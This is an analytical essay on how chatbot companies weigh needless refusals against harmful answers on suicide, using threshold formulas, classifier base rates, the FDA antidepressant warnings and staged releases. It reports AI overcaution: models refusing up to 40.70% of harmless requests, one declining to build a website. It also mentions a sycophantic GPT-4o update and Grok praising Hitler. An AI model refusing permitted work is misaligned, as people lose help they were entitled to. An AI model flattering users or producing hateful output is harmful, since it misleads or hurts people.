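Adding *pR* to both sides gives *p*(*R* + *H*) > *R*, so the chatbot should refuse when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

Suppose that helping people write a story in which a character dies by suicide would lead to harm in one case in 500 (0.2%). A company that counts a needless refusal as 1 and a harmful answer as 999 gets a threshold of 1/1,000, or 0.1%, and should refuse. Another company also counts a harmful answer as 999 but counts a needless refusal as 4, because some of these writers are trying to make sense of a death in their own family. Its threshold is 4/1,003, or about 0.4%, and it should answer.

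The two companies agree on the facts. Research could show them what people do after a refusal, but not how many writers would have to be disappointed for the harm to equal one death. Many people would rather not make that comparison, but a company that treats a death as infinitely bad has to set its threshold at zero and refuse everything, because every answer carries some risk.

A company's losses also differ from society's. Before families began to sue, a harmful answer in a private conversation probably cost OpenAI very little, while a needless refusal could drive away a subscriber. Lawsuits bring the company's *H* closer to society's.

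The formula assumes that refusing prevents the harm. If the person would find the same answer elsewhere half the time, *H* should be half as large, which roughly doubles the threshold. If refusing leaves a suicidal person more alone, *H* shrinks further. The estimate of *p* must also cover the whole conversation. Adam Raine's remark that he was building a character suggests a low risk on its own but a very high one after months of messages about his own suicide.

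Estimating *p* better can reduce both kinds of error, even if people disagree about how bad each one is. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and several almost never complied with harmful ones. One model declined to build a website because it would feature "debatable content". With only 21 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, and comparing different models doesn't show what happens when a company changes one model's threshold. Still, the wide range suggests that many refusals don't improve safety.

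### Rare danger among 800 million users

A company can apply the rule only after it has estimated who is at risk, and people at risk are a tiny minority. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Users at risk | Other users |
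|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.2 million | 798.8 million |
| The classifier flags | 1.08 million | 8 million |
| The classifier does not flag | 120,000 | 790.8 million |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier sounds accurate. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14% without missing any more people in danger. Raising the score that triggers a flag would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more of those people.

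Human review can catch false alarms, but checking nine million a week at five minutes each would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. A slower, more accurate model could sort the flags first. If it kept 80% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, about a million would remain, 84% of them correct, and about 2,100 reviewers could handle them. However, the two stages together would find only 72% of the people at risk. OpenAI's self-harm alerts need far fewer reviewers because they cover only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's and adults who have named a contact.

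False alarms matter less if the chatbot's response is mild. The same formula can give each response its own threshold, where *p* is now the chance that the user is in danger and *H* is the harm that the response would prevent. The costs in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost if unneeded (*R*) | Harm prevented if needed (*H*) | Respond this way if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about suicidal thoughts and mention a crisis line | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% |
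| Decline the dangerous part of a request | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Alert a parent or trusted contact | 200 | 800 | 20% |

On these numbers, a flag with a 12% chance of being correct justifies asking the user and withholding dangerous details, but it doesn't justify an alert until a reviewer has looked at the case and raised the estimate above 20%. With a single threshold for every response, the system would either alert far too many families or wait far too long to ask the user a question.

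The same reasoning supports separate limits for minors. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, that "a single default can't capture every preference". Risk also differs between groups. If 1% of teenage users were at risk, the classifier described above would be right about nearly half of those it flagged, so a company could act on a flag sooner. The harm done by intervening differs too, and doesn't always favour stricter treatment of minors. A teenager loses little if a chatbot declines romantic roleplay, but an alert to a violent parent can do much more damage than an alert to a friend whom an adult has chosen.

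### How visible harm distorts the estimates

A death can produce a lawsuit, a transcript and a photograph of a child, while a refused request for help leaves no trace if the person tells nobody. After a death, *H* therefore seems enormous and *R* close to nothing, whatever their real sizes.

In quiet periods the bias is toward leniency, because users complain about needless refusals at once while serious harm takes months to emerge. In April 2025 Altman told Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, that OpenAI had relaxed its limits on images after finding that users wanted something different from what "the elites in the room" had expected. He added that "we couldn't point to real world harm", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*. That may have been a fair reason to loosen image rules, but it would be a poor reason to loosen the rules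 for private conversations about suicide, where a company can miss harm for a long time.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit helps beliefs about a danger spread in a cascade. A striking event leads some people to voice alarm. Others adopt the belief because they have little information of their own, or repeat it because doubting it would look bad. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein blame cascades for costly mistakes over the chemical waste at Love Canal and the apple pesticide Alar.

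Fear can also make people ignore probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment on arsenic in drinking water, in which people given a vivid description of the cancer would pay the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted nearly the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its probability was 1% or 100%. In the formula for refusal, this amounts to dropping *p* and comparing only *H* with *R*. A company that did so would refuse almost any question that mentioned suicide. But *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) notes that people who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as nonexistent, so the error can favour loosening as well.

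Some harms also come to light sooner than others, which biases a threshold set by harm. xAI switched off Grok on the day it praised Hitler, because anyone could read the posts. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations only after his death, and sued 137 days after he died. Suppose, using an invented rate, that a flawed default caused one extra death a year for every 10 million users. Among 800 million users, it would cause about 30 deaths in 137 days. Any such delay means that companies will correct public embarrassments sooner than private dangers that may be much worse.

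The cases that become public are an unusual sample. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) drew 36 cases from 71 news articles. Where the articles gave enough detail, 57% concerned a suicide. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical records in only one. Of 60 articles, 51 included calls for regulation. The search terms included "ChatGPT suicide", which will have increased the share of deaths. Several articles could also cover the same person.

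*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts collected by survey, 95 from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. The accounts often described delusional beliefs, heavy use and a chatbot that seemed to confirm the beliefs. The respondents chose to take part, so the sample is no more representative than the news coverage. But a company would concentrate on suicide if it knew only the news coverage and on delusions if it knew only the survey. Lawsuits are an even more selective sample, because each requires a transcript, a willing plaintiff and a lawyer who expects to win.

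Finally, a company under pressure may repair only what has just gone wrong. xAI replayed the threads that had triggered Grok's failures in July 2025, but four months later the bot repeated a Holocaust denier's claim in calm, technical French. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT on suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance, but its models still scored badly on eating disorders. Governments do this too. *Policy Shock*, a book on the aftermath of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses that range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to stronger incentives and reorganised institutions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, Carrigan and Coglianese found that critics and lawmakers typically turn to regulation first after a disaster. In the chatbot cases, attention likewise went first to the written rules, which were public, although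 training and missing alerts may have mattered more.

### The antidepressant warnings

American drug regulation offers a disturbing example of how a safety measure can do harm that is hard to see. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants may be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. It required a boxed warning for patients under 18 in 2005 and extended it to young adults in 2007. The agency intended the warnings to make doctors watch these patients more closely.

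*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) identified 34 studies of what followed the warnings and relied on the 11 with the soundest designs. The one study that measured monitoring found no increase. Several others found that young people received less mental health care. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts, then rose markedly, and so did suicide deaths. *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* reports that antidepressant treatment and use fell by 20% to 50% in seven of the studies. Stephen Soumerai, one of the researchers, suggested that the FDA make the warnings less prominent or remove them.

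The studies do not rule out every other cause of the rise in deaths, but they tested whether a warning about suicide leads people to give up something that was protecting them. Companies have not checked this possibility with chatbots. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) argues more generally that every precaution creates hazards of its own.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because antidepressants had gone through clinical trials and nobody has comparable evidence that ChatGPT helps people who are suicidal. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026) cites early randomised trials in which therapy chatbots considerably reduced patients' symptoms, but those chatbots were built for treatment, and a general chatbot may do less good or more harm. Restricting ChatGPT could therefore do much less harm than frightening doctors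 away from a drug that works. It would probably still do some harm, and the FDA's experience is a reason to measure how much.

### The case for reacting

An incident is still evidence, and in many cases ignoring it would be worse than overreacting to it. Bennear (2017) observes in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* that inquiries after a crisis too often find that policy had not allowed for extreme events. The levees that failed in Hurricane Katrina, for example, were built for "standard" hurricanes. OpenAI's older self-harm test had a similar fault, since it missed GPT-4o's weakness in longer conversations.

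Public alarm can also force attention to a problem that experts have neglected. Kuran and Sunstein themselves accept that campaigns built on striking cases often do good by overcoming public apathy. The Raines' lawsuit, for example, probably hastened ChatGPT's parental controls.

OpenAI makes a more ambitious argument, that companies have to release AI systems to learn how to make them safe. *Language model safety and misuse* reported that OpenAI had learned far more from giving developers access to its models for two years than it could have from research alone, and that people often misused the models in ways other than those it had feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this approach with the company's initial decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. The company now expects AI to improve step by step, so people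 can learn from each system how to handle the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

At TED, Anderson told Altman that a good safety record was beside the point with a technology growing this fast, and that people needed to know a company could shut things down quickly if it saw danger. Altman agreed that this mattered, but argued that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that companies that respond to exponential progress only once they can observe its effects will inevitably respond too late.

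Altman gave that interview on 11 April 2025, the day Adam Raine died. The coincidence proves nothing about the cause of his death, but it shows that "low stakes" is ambiguous, because another ChatGPT update may pose little risk to humanity and still could endanger a user's life.

Learning from release works well when the company notices a mistake quickly and can undo it. OpenAI largely managed both with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. But a suicide can't be undone, the company may hear of it only months later, and the person who died never agreed to let the company learn this way.

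A death after a chatbot has turned someone away is also irreversible, so irreversibility does not settle the matter in favour of refusal. It does justify making changes in either direction slowly, with few people exposed and someone checking the results. OpenAI partly accepts this in its statement of principles, which advises acting before risks fully materialise and foresees releasing some systems only to trusted users or in restricted settings.

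### Testing and releasing in stages

Simulated conversations are the safest way to test a looser rule because no real users are exposed to it. A company planning to relax its guidance on suicide could run the old and new versions through the same long conversations, some with a user in danger and some with a novelist or a grieving relative, and count the harmful answers and needless refusals under each. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI, in its haste to launch GPT-4o, cut short the work of finding contradictions in its rules. Whether or not that is true, long simulations would probably reveal a conflict between "stay in the conversation" and "do not enable self-harm."

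Simulations miss whatever their designers did not think of, so a company also needs to release changes gradually. But a small release protects people only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI first tried its flattering update on a small number of users, and they liked it. In its account of the failure, OpenAI said the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. It promised to let problems with behaviour or personality block a launch, even when the user figures looked good, and to consider adding a trial phase for volunteers.

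A company can't judge a gradual release by counting deaths. At the hypothetical rate of one extra death a year per 10 million users, a trial with 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users would cause less than one death a year, too few to notice. Bad replies are much easier to count. About 12,000 of those 8 million users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. By a standard calculation, reviewing about 1,140 conversations under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe replies from 2% to 4%. The company would need users' consent to read the conversations, and users who consent may differ from those who don't.

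OpenAI has shown that a limited release can work this way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that only some staff could use. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting a limited group use it again.

### Deciding in advance when to reverse

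A company that decides what counts as failure after seeing the results can choose whichever measure is more convenient. In August 2026, OpenAI's simulated conversations showed a new model getting worse on self-harm, but an experiment with real users did not, and OpenAI released the model. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it if OpenAI had published beforehand which result would determine the release.

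Medical researchers routinely make such commitments. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a chatbot called AMIE interviewed 100 patients at a clinic while a physician watched every conversation live. The researchers had written down that the physician should step in if there was a concern about immediate harm, emotional distress or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to in any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, which would be intolerable for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

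Nobody could supervise all of ChatGPT's conversations live, but a company can still decide, before loosening a safeguard, what would make it stop. For instance, it could commit to restoring the stricter rule if more than 2% of the replies to at-risk users in a weekly sample were unsafe.

Tightening also needs conditions for reversal. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that lawmakers typically pass major American financial laws in a crisis, when they know little about its causes, adopt ill-fitting ready-made solutions, and then find the laws very hard to repeal. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021) recommends giving such laws an expiry date. Gersen, a legal scholar, likewise thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because they allow experiments and counteract some of the biases that follow a frightening event. Kysar disagrees in *Lasting Legislation*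 (2011), arguing that the expected benefits do not materialise and that expiry dates harm the political process.

Kysar's objection concerns legislatures and applies less to a company, which can change its rules without a vote. Companies are more likely to change them too readily. Altman announced a relaxation 49 days after the Raines sued, before age prediction was ready. A review date with published criteria would discourage both restrictions that nobody revisits and relaxations that follow the latest complaints.

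### Reporting harm and recording changes

Drug regulators expect trials to miss rare side effects, so they also collect reports after a drug goes on sale. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which people report suspected side effects of medicines, to mental health harms from AI. It also suggests that investigators could use secure conversation logs much as air crash investigators use flight recorders. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a similar public register, and for scientific evaluation before release, as with medical devices.

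Such reports are harder to use for chatbots than for drugs. A drug keeps the same composition and comes in known doses, whereas ChatGPT's model, instructions and filters change several times a year and each conversation is different. A report would have to record the model version and the account's settings, which users rarely know. Chatbots are easier to investigate in one way, because the company may have a full transcript of the conversation, while doctors have no such record of what a drug did inside a patient. Using those transcripts would require strict privacy rules.

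Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of harm reports depends on how readily people report harm, how many people use the system, and how often use leads to harm. If reports doubled while use tripled, and people reported as readily as before, harm per use would have fallen by a third.

Their own case study illustrates the difficulty. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the 12 described individual people, so almost all of the increase in cases came from safety tests and broad reports, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Companies that publish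 such figures will look more dangerous than those that keep them private, unless every company has to report.

Existing laws would not fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU requires some AI companies to report serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish the reports. California's law on advanced AI models, and New York's from 2027, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so they probably would not cover a single suicide.

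Reports of harm are most useful alongside a dated record of what each company changed. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. A full record would also include changes to classifiers and to the instructions for people who rate training answers, and the date each version reached users. Researchers could then check whether reports of a particular harm rose after a given change. Publishing exact trigger scores might help people evade the filters, so a company could publish the date, subject and direction of each change and give the scores to an independent auditor.
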